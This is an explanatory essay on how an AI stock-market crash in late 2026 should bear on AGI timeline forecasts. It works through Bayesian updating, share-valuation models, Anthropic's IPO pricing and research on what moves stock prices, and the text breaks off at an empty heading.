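# What an AI Market Crash Should Imply for AGI Timeline Estimates

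## What does it mean to update a timeline on a crash?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades. Most rest on test results, growth in the computing power used for AI, and the opinions of people in the field. Stock prices are another possible source of evidence, because an AI company's share price depends partly on what investors expect AI to be able to do. If these prices collapse, a forecaster has to decide whether to expect AGI later than before, and by how much. Forecasters face this decision now because AI shares fell sharply from October 2026. On 1 December, the chipmaker Nvidia stood about 34 per cent below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

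### Timelines, and how far they differ

To forecasters, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives, with some probability left for the possibility that it never does. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, which hides how the probability is spread. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, explain in a footnote to it that the story showed roughly their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median was somewhat later. The two dates differ because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, which makes the distribution lopsided. A reply in the comments on the blog of the AI Futures Project, their forecasting group, adds that news in favour of a later date may also leave a forecaster less certain, since the probability then spreads over more years.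 If a crash is bad news for AGI, it could well widen a timeline as well as move it.

Forecasters also date different milestones. The AI Futures Project uses two. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group equates with AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026, the group clarified that its dates assume AI is developed as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

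Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, asks about a "general AI system" and a "weakly general" one. For the stronger version, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try to tell it from a person by exchanging text, images and audio with it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria. The Decoder reports that the weaker version requires only tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as doing the math section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from a picture.

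The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, uses the most demanding definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to be on the market, to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

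| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
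| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

The dates in the last row make the panel's forecast look earlier than it is, because they assume that most panelists will come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying by that figure gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, though the 80 per cent and the dates are medians of separate answers. The panel's superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047 under the same assumption.

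Even forecasters who share a model and a blog can continue to disagree about timelines. The AI Futures Project's August update shortened its timelines slightly. Its third author, Brendan Halstead, put 60 per cent on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, having lowered the model's outputs of 70 and nearly 90 per cent because he found them too confident. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report from a July interview that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) observed that Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was then less than two and a half years away, and that his and Lifland's views had still not moved closer together. One of the two replied that he found this somewhat concerning.

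Forecasts also move a long way without any crash. At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, with a 25% chance that it would arrive after June 2045. These figures appear beside the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A year later, the median date had moved earlier by more than two and a half years. None of these numbers reflects a considered response to the sell-off. The panel answered in spring, the Metaculus figures date from the sell-off's first weeks, and the AI Futures Project had listed no new timelines update by 24 November. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion and finds none of the forecasts especially reliable. Forecasters therefore start from very different estimates, and a rule for updating on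 a crash has to work for all of them.

### Three events that people call a crash

An AI market crash is a fall of at least 20 per cent, within months, in the market value of companies whose price depends on AI. The threshold is a convention that financial reporters also use to mark a bear market, as in CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). People also use "crash" for two other events, and they need not happen together.

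One is a failure of credit, in which lenders refuse to lend to AI companies or ask for interest so high that borrowing makes no sense. A rich company that pays for its data centres out of profits can ignore this for a while, but a small one that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out may not survive. The other is a fall in investment, in which companies order fewer chips and build fewer data centres. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, describes how one event could lead to the next: lower share prices make financing harder, companies postpone data centres, their suppliers lose orders, and the lost revenue reduces investment further.

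Every link in that chain can break. A company with cash may keep building while its shares fall, and a company whose shares are doing well may cut its plans because it cannot get electricity. This difference matters a great deal for timelines because training models takes chips, and a share price only reflects what investors will pay. A forecaster who hears of a "crash" needs to know whether share prices fell, companies cut their building plans, or both, before changing any estimate.

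### Odds, likelihood ratios and screening off

The standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes's rule, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds the forecaster should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

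Suppose a household thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a pipe under the floor is leaking, and then gets an unusually high water bill. The chance of such a bill is 90 per cent if there is a leak and 30 per cent if there isn't, since guests or a dry summer in the garden could also cause one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds of a leak rise from 1:4 to 3:4. That is a probability of about 43 per cent, which is enough to worry about but not yet enough to justify taking up the floor.

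For a crash, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the crash if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI is far off. A ratio below 1 makes near AGI less likely. If share prices had a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year whether AGI was near or far, the ratio would be 1, and the forecaster should not change the estimate, however large the losses.

"Near" needs a cut-off date, and the ratio depends on which date is chosen. A forecaster can avoid choosing one by applying the rule to the whole timeline, multiplying the probability of each arrival year by the probability of seeing the crash if AGI were to arrive in that year, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The size of the update also depends on the starting probability. A ratio of 0.8, picked only to show the arithmetic, lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 44 and one of 20 per cent to 17.

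The same rule requires a forecaster's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold with and without a crash, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a forecaster puts 30 per cent on AGI by some date, thinks a crash has a 20 per cent chance of happening this year, and would drop to 24 per cent if it did. They must then rise to 31.5 per cent if the year passes without one (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 31.5 = 30). Anyone who would lengthen their timeline after a crash should therefore shorten it gradually as time passes without one.

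How much evidence a crash adds depends on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose the household closes every tap overnight and sees that the water meter does not move. The high bill is now almost no evidence of a leak, because it was only an indirect sign of escaping water and the household has checked for that directly. The meter reading *screens off* the bill. In general, evidence E screens off a crash C from a claim H when the probability of H given both E and C equals the probability of H given E alone. Equivalently, the crash has a likelihood ratio of 1 for someone who already knows E.

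A fall in share prices may tell a forecaster little new, because investors form their view of AI largely from public facts. If prices fall after a disappointing new model, a forecaster who has studied that model's test results has already used the news. The same can happen with sales figures. One of the methods the AI Futures Project uses to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. Someone who relies on that method and then lengthens the timeline again because shares fell on weak revenue is counting the same fact twice. Still, the facts a forecaster has seen rarely account for all the information in a price, since investors may know about unreleased products or customers who are about to leave. The right likelihood ratio therefore depends on everything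 the forecaster has already seen, and it will usually be closer to 1 than the ratio for someone who has seen only the price.

### What goes into a share price

A share is a claim on future profits, and investors value a dollar next year below a dollar today. Let D be the profit a company will pay out next year, g the rate at which those payments grow each year after that, and r the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. Today's price P is then the sum D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + …, and so on for ever, which simplifies to

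P = D/(r − g)

as long as r is greater than g. No real company grows at a constant rate for ever, and for one that is doubling its sales every year an analyst would forecast the early years one by one. The formula still shows what can move a price.

With a payment of $4, a discount rate of 8 per cent and growth of 4 per cent, the price is 4/(0.08 − 0.04) = $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3 per cent, the price drops to $80. It also drops to $80 if they keep the forecast but require a return of 9 per cent, because interest rates have risen or because they have become more nervous. Both drops are crashes by the definition above, and the price alone does not show which one happened. Only the lower growth forecast could reflect a changed view of AI, and even that is a view about one company's profits rather than about what machines will be able to do.

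The formula also explains why shares in fast-growing companies swing so much. In the example, r and g are four points apart, and widening that gap by one point removes a fifth of the value. If they were eight points apart, the same change would remove about a ninth. When more of a company's value lies in the distant future, a smaller change in investors' assumptions is enough to cause a crash.

### Evidence and cause

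A crash can affect a timeline estimate in two ways. It may reveal something that was already true, for instance that well-informed investors have lost confidence in AI. The evidential effect is the change in the estimate that this justifies. A crash may also change the world, by making money for chips scarcer, driving staff out of AI companies or changing what governments do. The causal effect is the change in the estimate that follows from those consequences. In the household's case, the high bill is evidence of a leak, and paying it may leave too little money to fix the pipe.

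Either effect can occur without the other. A banking crisis that began in commercial property might deprive AI companies of money without providing evidence about AI. A fall in share prices might reflect real doubts about the technology but leave construction untouched, because the builders already had the cash and had signed the contracts. The evidential effect is how far the timeline should still move if a government replaced every dollar of investment the crash took away. The causal effect is how much later AGI would come if the same amount of money disappeared for a reason known to have nothing to do with AI.

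Forecasters who skip this step tend to count the same effect twice. Suppose the forecaster who goes from 30 to 24 per cent on the evidence of a crash also thinks that scarce money would push a tenth of the remaining early arrivals past the cut-off date. Lowering the estimate again, to 21.6 per cent, is sound if the drop to 24 reflected only what the crash revealed. But if the forecaster arrived at 24 by checking how often crashes came before long delays in past technologies, the estimate already includes the effect of scarce money, because those delays happened while investors were holding back money. Taking off a further tenth would then count that effect again.

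The starting forecast can also cause double counting. The AI Futures Project's model takes the growth of computing power as an input. Halstead noted in August that the series behind this input dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more capital spending on AI. A forecaster who feeds lower spending into such a model after a crash has already accounted for the lost investment. They should lengthen the timeline further only if the crash revealed something about AI that wasn't already clear from the spending figures or the test results.

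## What do AI share prices say about when AGI will arrive?

A share price combines the knowledge of many people. One fund pays for surveys of the companies that buy AI software, another estimates how many chips a factory will ship next spring, and each moves the price a little by trading on what it has learned. An investor who overpays for Nvidia loses money, so investors have more reason to be careful than someone giving a survey a date for AGI. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices reflect all available information. If it held for AI shares, a forecaster could learn a good deal from a crash without knowing why anybody sold.

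AI share prices cannot reflect everything that investors could find out about AI companies. If they did, investors who paid for research would gain nothing from it, so they would stop paying, and prices would no longer reflect its findings. Grossman and Stiglitz set out this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, prices only partially reflect what informed traders know, which leaves those traders enough profit to cover the cost of their research.

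Investors can estimate a chipmaker's sales for next quarter fairly cheaply, and those who get them right make money within months. Finding out whether today's training methods will lead to AGI by 2030 would be very expensive, if it is possible at all, and an investor who gets it right may wait years to profit. AI share prices therefore probably reflect much better information about next year's chip orders than about AGI.

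### From a share price to an arrival date

Even if investors were perfectly informed, share prices would reflect expected profits, which are only indirect evidence of when AGI will arrive. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's appendix to a 2023 post, calls inferring arrival dates from share prices futile and gives four reasons.

The reason they considered most important is that shareholders profit from AGI only if it is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. A misaligned AGI might kill everyone, which would make shares worthless. Share prices therefore reflect only the futures in which AGI goes reasonably well. If investors came to expect AGI sooner but also to think it more dangerous, AI share prices could stay the same or even fall.

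Shareholders might also receive little of the profit from an AGI that went well. OpenAI at the time limited how much its investors could earn, other companies might promise to give away extraordinary profits, and a government might nationalise the developer. Anthropic's stock exchange listing has done little to weaken this objection. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion* reports that the company is a benefit corporation, which lets it pursue other aims alongside profit, and that its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes. Outside shareholders therefore have a claim on its profits but cannot force the company to pay them out.

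One objection to inferring AGI timelines from share prices is that the company that builds AGI may not be publicly traded. In 2023, an investor who expected OpenAI to succeed within a year could not buy its shares, so that expectation would not have appeared in any share index. Anthropic's listing has weakened this objection. It began trading on 19 November 2026, the first developer of frontier models to do so, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI may follow in 2027.

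Anthropic, though, listed about six weeks after the crash, so its shares have no earlier price for comparison. The closest substitute is the value that prospective buyers put on the company. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports valuations of up to $2tn in early October. Buyers made the larger of two cuts, to between $1.4tn and $1.5tn, after a briefing on the company's finances. They then lowered their valuations to between $1.2tn and $1.3tn after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November. The new share price is also erratic. On the first day it opened 34 per cent above the offer price of $83 and closed 17 per cent above it, and it is hard to believe that anyone's view of AGI changed that much within a day.

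The last of the four reasons concerns the discount rate. People who expect to be much richer in future want to spend some of that money now, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. Economists often approximate the result as r = δ + g/ψ. Here δ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of the economy, and ψ, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. If dividends grow in line with the economy, then P = D/(r − g) becomes

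P/D = 1/(δ + (1/ψ − 1)g)

Faster growth lowers share prices when ψ is below 1 and raises them when ψ is above 1. (Chow and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round.) For example, if δ = 2 per cent and ψ = 0.5, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 5 per cent raises the discount rate from 6 to 12 per cent, and share prices fall by 43 per cent, from 25 times dividends to about 14. Economists disagree about the value of ψ. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane, who argues that in practice faster growth lowers share prices, but they say only that the net effect is not obvious.

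The discount rate on shares could rise even if interest rates did not. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper with a model in which AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the return on safe assets falls to near zero. In the model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent because shares become much riskier.

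A commenter on the appendix suggested partly avoiding this problem by comparing AI shares with other shares. A rise in interest rates lowers the prices of both, so much of its effect should cancel out. Some remains because shares whose value lies further in the future lose more. If the gap between r and g is 4 percentage points for an AI company and 8 for a supermarket, adding one point to both discount rates lowers the AI company's share price by a tenth relative to the supermarket's, even without any news about AI.

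Comparing the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date doesn't reveal how likely investors think it is that misaligned AI will cause extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the ratio between the two prices depends only on the futures in which money is still worth something. An investor's estimate of the chance of extinction could double without changing that ratio, as long as the relative odds of the futures without extinction stayed the same.

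Chow and colleagues would rather look at real interest rates than share prices. Another commenter defended using share prices because fund managers are paid to know which shares will outperform, while nobody is paid to tell clients to spend their savings because the world may end. If so, investors have a stronger incentive to correct a mispriced AI share than a mispriced interest rate.

### AI shares as insurance

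AI shares may be expensive partly because people are afraid of AI. Someone who could lose their job to AI can buy shares that would do well if that happened, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) calculates how much this could add to the price. His model includes a fixed chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. It raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes only 75 per cent as much as before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The dividends of AI companies roughly triple. Under the model's assumption about risk aversion, a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar about three times as much as before, so households will pay a lot today for shares that would pay out then.

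In the model, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times when the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 per cent. When the chance is 0.1 per cent, AI shares cost 10.4 times their dividends and other shares 9.8 times.

The price of AI shares is sensitive to the yearly chance of a singularity, but other factors also affect it, so a crash is weaker evidence about timelines than it would otherwise be. Halving the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent lowers the multiple for AI shares by 42 per cent, to 15.5. If investors instead keep the chance at 1 per cent but come to believe that a fifth of singularities would cause human extinction, a risk they had previously ignored, the multiple falls by 23 per cent, to 20.5. That is enough to count as a crash, even though investors have not changed their minds about when the singularity will come. Chen's model also implies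 that a credible government promise to compensate households would lower the price, because households would need less insurance.

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, chose these parameters for illustration. He discloses that AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline. He also discloses that one proposition, on when households would block AI development, is wrong as written, though the share prices do not depend on it. A bigger weakness is that the paper has no direct evidence that investors buy AI shares as insurance. It cites the high prices of technology shares, but ordinary hopes of profit would explain those prices just as well.

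### Inferring beliefs from what companies build

Companies' spending also reveals what they expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155bn in 2022 to a forecast $755bn in 2026. They assume that a company keeps investing until the last dollar earns only the return its investors require. In their model, a company therefore wants X times as much equipment if AI becomes X times as productive.

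To find X, they suppose that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the $155bn spent in 2022 only replaced it. The companies must then have started with $620bn of it. They expect spending of $2,452bn from 2024 to 2027. This has to replace what wears out in the first year, expand the stock from 620 to 620X, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three years after that:

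2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (X − 1) + 0.75X]

The solution is X ≈ 2.7. Unless managers are wasting money, they must believe AI has made their part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive.

That is still a long way from AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter translate into 300 million additional workers producing $52tn a year. Reaching that would take roughly three more jumps of the same size. Their scenarios allow for up to two more by 2030, and the fastest adds 58 percentage points to GDP growth over the period. But the spending figures do not show that these jumps are likely. The paper assumes a 50 per cent chance of one in each of two years, and justifies this partly by the uncertainty of AGI forecasts, including the one on Metaculus. Citing the fast scenarios as support for the Metaculus forecast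 would therefore be circular.

The paper does use share prices for the years after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06 per cent of its price. If investors require about 8 per cent a year after inflation, the formula P = D/(r − g) implies that dividends will grow by about 7 per cent a year. If further AI jumps account for all of that growth, the chance of one each year must be about 4 per cent, since 0.04 × (2.7 − 1) ≈ 0.07. That estimate is probably too high, because many companies buy back their own shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share even when the business isn't growing.

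By the same method, if the index fell by a fifth and investors still required an 8 per cent return, dividends would be about 1.3 per cent of the price and the implied growth rate would drop from 6.9 to 6.7 per cent. The yearly chance of a jump would fall from 4.1 per cent to just under 4. In Chen's model, AI shares lose 42 per cent when the chance of a singularity halves, whereas here a fall half as large hardly changes the chance of a jump. The two models describe different shares and different events, but a forecaster who wants to derive a probability from a price has to use something like one of them, and the choice of model can affect the estimate more than the size of the crash does.

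Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, and that each company may be building as if it will win a market that only one can win. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the estimate measures what AI firms believe, and only under a range of assumptions. Because it measures firms' beliefs, a fall in share prices doesn't weaken this evidence if building plans stay the same.

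### Was AGI in the price before the crash?

Another commenter on the appendix pointed out that nobody can see what Nvidia would be worth if investors were sure that AGI would never come. The best available substitute is to calculate how much the company would have to sell to justify a given valuation.

Anthropic's offer price valued the company at around $1.5tn, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, had valued it at nearly the same figure. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) set out to value the company from its filing. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* lists his main assumptions: revenue of $1tn by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5 per cent and a required return of 9.74 per cent.

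A simplified calculation shows why the revenue has to be so large. Investors who want 9.74 per cent a year need their $1.5tn to grow to 1.5 × 1.0974¹⁰ ≈ $3.8tn in ten years. If the market then values Anthropic at 14 times its operating profit, an ordinary multiple for a large, established company, it would need about $270bn in operating profit. At that margin, this requires revenue of just under $1tn.

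Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96bn, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, or about $68bn a year. Reaching $1tn in ten years would take growth of 31 per cent a year. A software company growing at 15 per cent, which is good for a large one, would need 19 years to grow as much. Amazon grew about 27 per cent a year in the 2010s, from $34bn in revenue to $386bn. To justify its price, Anthropic therefore had to grow a little faster than Amazon did, from a base twice as large. That is demanding, but much slower than Anthropic was already growing. Its revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter alone, and at that pace would reach an annual rate of $1tn in under two years. Investors were therefore expecting its growth to slow sharply.

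The $2tn valuation that buyers had in mind in early October required more. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm New Constructs that justifying it would take profits twice Nvidia's by 2035. In the simplified calculation, it would take revenue of $1.3tn and growth of about 35 per cent a year, which still describes a very successful company.

Investors also seem to have valued Anthropic as they would an ordinary company. Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* reports that Wall Street based the company's value on revenue two years ahead. The offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its current annual revenue. Outlook Business gives multiples of 53 for Palantir and 41.6 for Cloudflare, two listed software companies, based on expected 2026 revenue.

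Suppose AGI arrived by 2036 and produced Amodei's $52tn a year, and Anthropic collected a tenth of that as revenue. With the same margin, multiple and required return, the company would be worth about $7.9tn today to an investor who was certain of this outcome. Investors who valued it at $1.5tn cannot have given that outcome more than about a 19 per cent chance, even if they thought the company would be worthless otherwise. If they expected Anthropic to collect only a twentieth, the maximum rises to about 38 per cent, and if they also expected a government to take half the profit, it rises to about 76 per cent. Someone who was fairly confident of AGI by 2036, but thought competition would pass most of the gains to customers, could therefore have thought $83 a share was about right.

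These calculations are sensitive to their assumptions. Damodaran's scenarios range from the company failing to it being worth $4.04tn. Phalippou (2026) objects in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that the inputs to such exercises usually matter far more than the mathematics.

Comparing AI companies with one another avoids some of these assumptions. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay responding to the scenario *AI 2027*, did this when investors valued OpenAI at $260bn, Anthropic at $61.5bn and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to release nothing before superintelligence, at $32bn. The essay found no reason to think OpenAI four times as likely as Anthropic to build AGI, but OpenAI had by far the better-known consumer product, which could explain the gap. Anthropic's valuation has since risen along with its sales, which fits this explanation. Its revenue went from $386m in 2024 to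 $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and its valuation has overtaken the $1.25tn at which OpenAI is reportedly raising money. The rise would also make sense if investors believed that AGI will come from the company with the best coding models. Since they valued Safe Superintelligence at $32bn when it had no sales, investors evidently put some money on AGI before the crash, but most of what they paid for the large developers can be explained without it.

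### If AGI was never in the price

On one view, if share prices never included AGI, their fall in October can't reflect a change in investors' expectations about it, so forecasters should leave their timelines alone. But this argument creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend an early date. If well-informed investors gave AGI almost no weight, that was already a reason to expect it later, and the crash didn't make that reason any stronger or weaker. A forecaster who trusts markets should have taken it into account before any shares fell.

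The argument is also incomplete, because ordinary AI revenue depends on many of the same advances as AGI. Damodaran expects Anthropic to reach $1tn through the most powerful models displacing well-paid office workers, rather than through chatbot subscriptions. AI that did this on that scale would already meet a fair part of the definition of AGI. If investors sell because customers have found that the models can't do the work, that is evidence against an early AGI date, even if those investors have never thought about AGI. The AI Futures Project relies on the same connection when it uses a developer's revenue to estimate how capable its models are.

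The connection is much weaker for a single company. Damodaran attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers it lost to OpenAI, a shortage of computing power, and businesses that switched to cheaper open-source models. None of these means that AI had become less useful, and the first only moved revenue from one developer to another. A forecaster would learn more from the whole industry's revenue, and more still from how much work customers give to AI, because revenue can also fall when prices do. Industry sales far below what investors had counted on could be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, but a fall in share prices shows only that investors have become less willing to bet on those sales.

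## Why can AI shares fall without bad news about AI's abilities?

Investors can think as highly of AI's abilities as ever and still pay less for AI shares. They may want a higher return for the risk, or expect competition to pass most of the gains to customers.

The formula P = D/(r − g) gives the price of a share, where D is next year's dividend, r is the annual return investors require and g is the annual dividend growth they expect. If D is $1, r is 9 per cent and g is 6 per cent, the price is $33.33. It falls by 25 per cent, to $25, if the required return rises to 10 per cent, if expected growth falls to 5 per cent, or if the required return rises and expected growth falls by half a point each.

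Investors can't tell from the price alone which of these happened, and waiting for the dividends doesn't help much. The second dividend after the crash would be $1.06 if only the required return had changed and $1.05 if growth had slowed. Even ten years later, the share would cost $44.8 in the first case and $40.7 in the second, if nothing else had changed.

Thinner profit margins can lower the share price more than either. Suppose the $1 dividend is the whole profit on $10 of sales. If competition cuts the margin from 10 to 5 per cent, while sales stay the same and AI works as well as before, the dividend drops to 50 cents and the price halves to $16.7.

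### Cash-flow news and discount-rate news

Economists have used historical data to work out which kind of change usually moves the market. In 1988, John Campbell and Robert Shiller developed the method that many of them still use. It splits the unexpected part of a share's return into cash-flow news, which changes expected future dividends, and discount-rate news, which changes the return investors require:

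unexpected return = cash-flow news − discount-rate news

In symbols, this is

h₁ − E₀h₁ = (E₁ − E₀) Σ ρʲ Δd₁₊ⱼ − (E₁ − E₀) Σ ρʲ h₁₊ⱼ

Here h₁ is this month's return, E₀ and E₁ are expectations before and after the month's news, and Δd is dividend growth. The number ρ is slightly below 1 and gives distant months less weight. The first sum starts with the current month and the second with the next one. The equation is close to simple arithmetic. If the price falls and dividends don't, each dollar invested now buys more dividends, so later returns must be higher.

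Campbell (1990), in *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, applied the method to the New York Stock Exchange from 1927 to 1988. He had no record of what investors expected, so he estimated it by forecasting each month's return from the previous month's return, the ratio of dividends to prices, and the short-term interest rate compared with its average over the past year. He then extended these forecasts to later months to calculate how much each month's surprises changed expected future returns. He counted that change as discount-rate news and the rest of that month's unexpected return as cash-flow news.

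Cash-flow news accounted for slightly more than a third of the variance in unexpected returns, and discount-rate news for slightly less than a third. The rest came from the correlation between the two, since bad cash-flow news tended to coincide with higher discount rates. From 1952 to 1988, discount-rate news accounted for three-quarters of the variance and cash-flow news for an eighth.

Changes in required returns had such a large effect because they lasted. When the expected return for the next month rose by one percentage point, prices fell by about 5 per cent, because the returns expected for the following months rose too. In the worked example, the rise from 9 to 10 per cent is permanent. If it lasted a single year, the price would fall by less than 1 per cent. Most of the discount-rate news was about the extra return investors want for holding shares, and changes in real interest rates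 explained little. Campbell and Ammer's *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?* (1991) found the same for the postwar decades.

Campbell's estimates have wide margins of error, and cash-flow news becomes more important if the forecasts leave out the ratio of dividends to prices. The method also counts whatever the forecasts fail to explain as cash-flow news, so the split could change if investors knew things his three variables didn't capture.

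Surveys of forecasts made at the time give nearly the opposite answer. Delao and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, found that expected growth in dividends and earnings accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio and at least 63 per cent of that in its price-earnings ratio. The returns people expected hardly moved.

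Both results can be right if investors' forecasts are often wrong. Suppose investors become too pessimistic about profits and sell. Profits then turn out better than they expected, the price recovers, and anyone who bought at the bottom earns a high return. Campbell's method would class the fall as discount-rate news because high returns followed it, but a survey taken at the time would have recorded lower profit forecasts. Delao and Myers found that forecasts moved with prices even when prices failed to predict later growth, and that short-term forecasts mattered more than long-term ones. Under either explanation, a fall in the whole market has usually been weak evidence about profits in the distant future, the part of the forecast most relevant to AGI.

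Profits probably explain more of the movement in a single AI company's share price than in a market index. When one developer takes a customer from another, the gain and the loss cancel out in the index. When investors get nervous, they mark down every share at once, so the losses don't cancel out. A crash across all AI shares falls somewhere between the single-company and whole-market cases.

### Prices that move more than the news

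Shiller (1981), *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, tested whether changes in expected dividends could explain the swings in American share prices. For each year from 1871, Shiller calculated what shares would have been worth to someone who knew every later dividend. If the market price is the best available forecast of that value, it should vary less than the value does, because a forecast leaves out whatever nobody could foresee. Instead, the price varied far more, and Shiller's measures of volatility were five to thirteen times too high for news about dividends to explain. Even in the Great Depression, dividends on the S&P index were far below their long-run trend in only four years, which is not nearly enough to justify the fall in prices from 1929 to 1932.

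Changing interest rates could reconcile the theory with the price swings, but Shiller calculated that real rates would have had to range from about −4 to 13.5 per cent. Later work, such as *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* (Anghel and Caraiani, 2021), has softened his result without overturning it.

Shiller acknowledged that the price swings could also have been reasonable if investors had good reason to fear a disaster that never came. The dividends actually paid would then understate how uncertain the future was. He doubted this because nothing in a century of data could justify the swings. The objection is stronger for AI shares because AGI would have no precedent, so past dividends can't show how much a share price should move when the probability of AGI changes. A large swing could be a sensible reaction to a change in that probability even if AGI never arrives.

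Swings in investor mood make any particular crash weaker evidence about AGI timelines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real disappointment with AI causes a crash in 5 per cent of years if AGI is near and 10 per cent if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5. If mood alone causes a crash in a further 15 per cent of years in both cases, the ratio becomes 20/25 = 0.8, and the forecaster should update much less.

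Share price movements are often hard to explain, even afterwards, though newspapers nearly always offer a reason for a fall. In *R^2* (1988), Richard Roll tried to explain the returns of large companies' shares using economy-wide influences, the returns of other shares in the same industry, and published news about each company. Even with hindsight, he could explain only about 35 per cent of the variation in monthly returns and 20 per cent in daily ones. Leaving out the days around news reports barely improved the fit. One possible reason is that traders act on private information. The unexplained movements would then be more interesting to a forecaster, but no easier to interpret.

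Movements in the stock market as a whole are also hard to explain. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers struggled to attribute more than a third of the variance in market returns to economic news, and they found that large moves often came on days without major news. A headline that links a fall in AI shares to a new model may therefore be a guess.

### Interest rates and risk aversion

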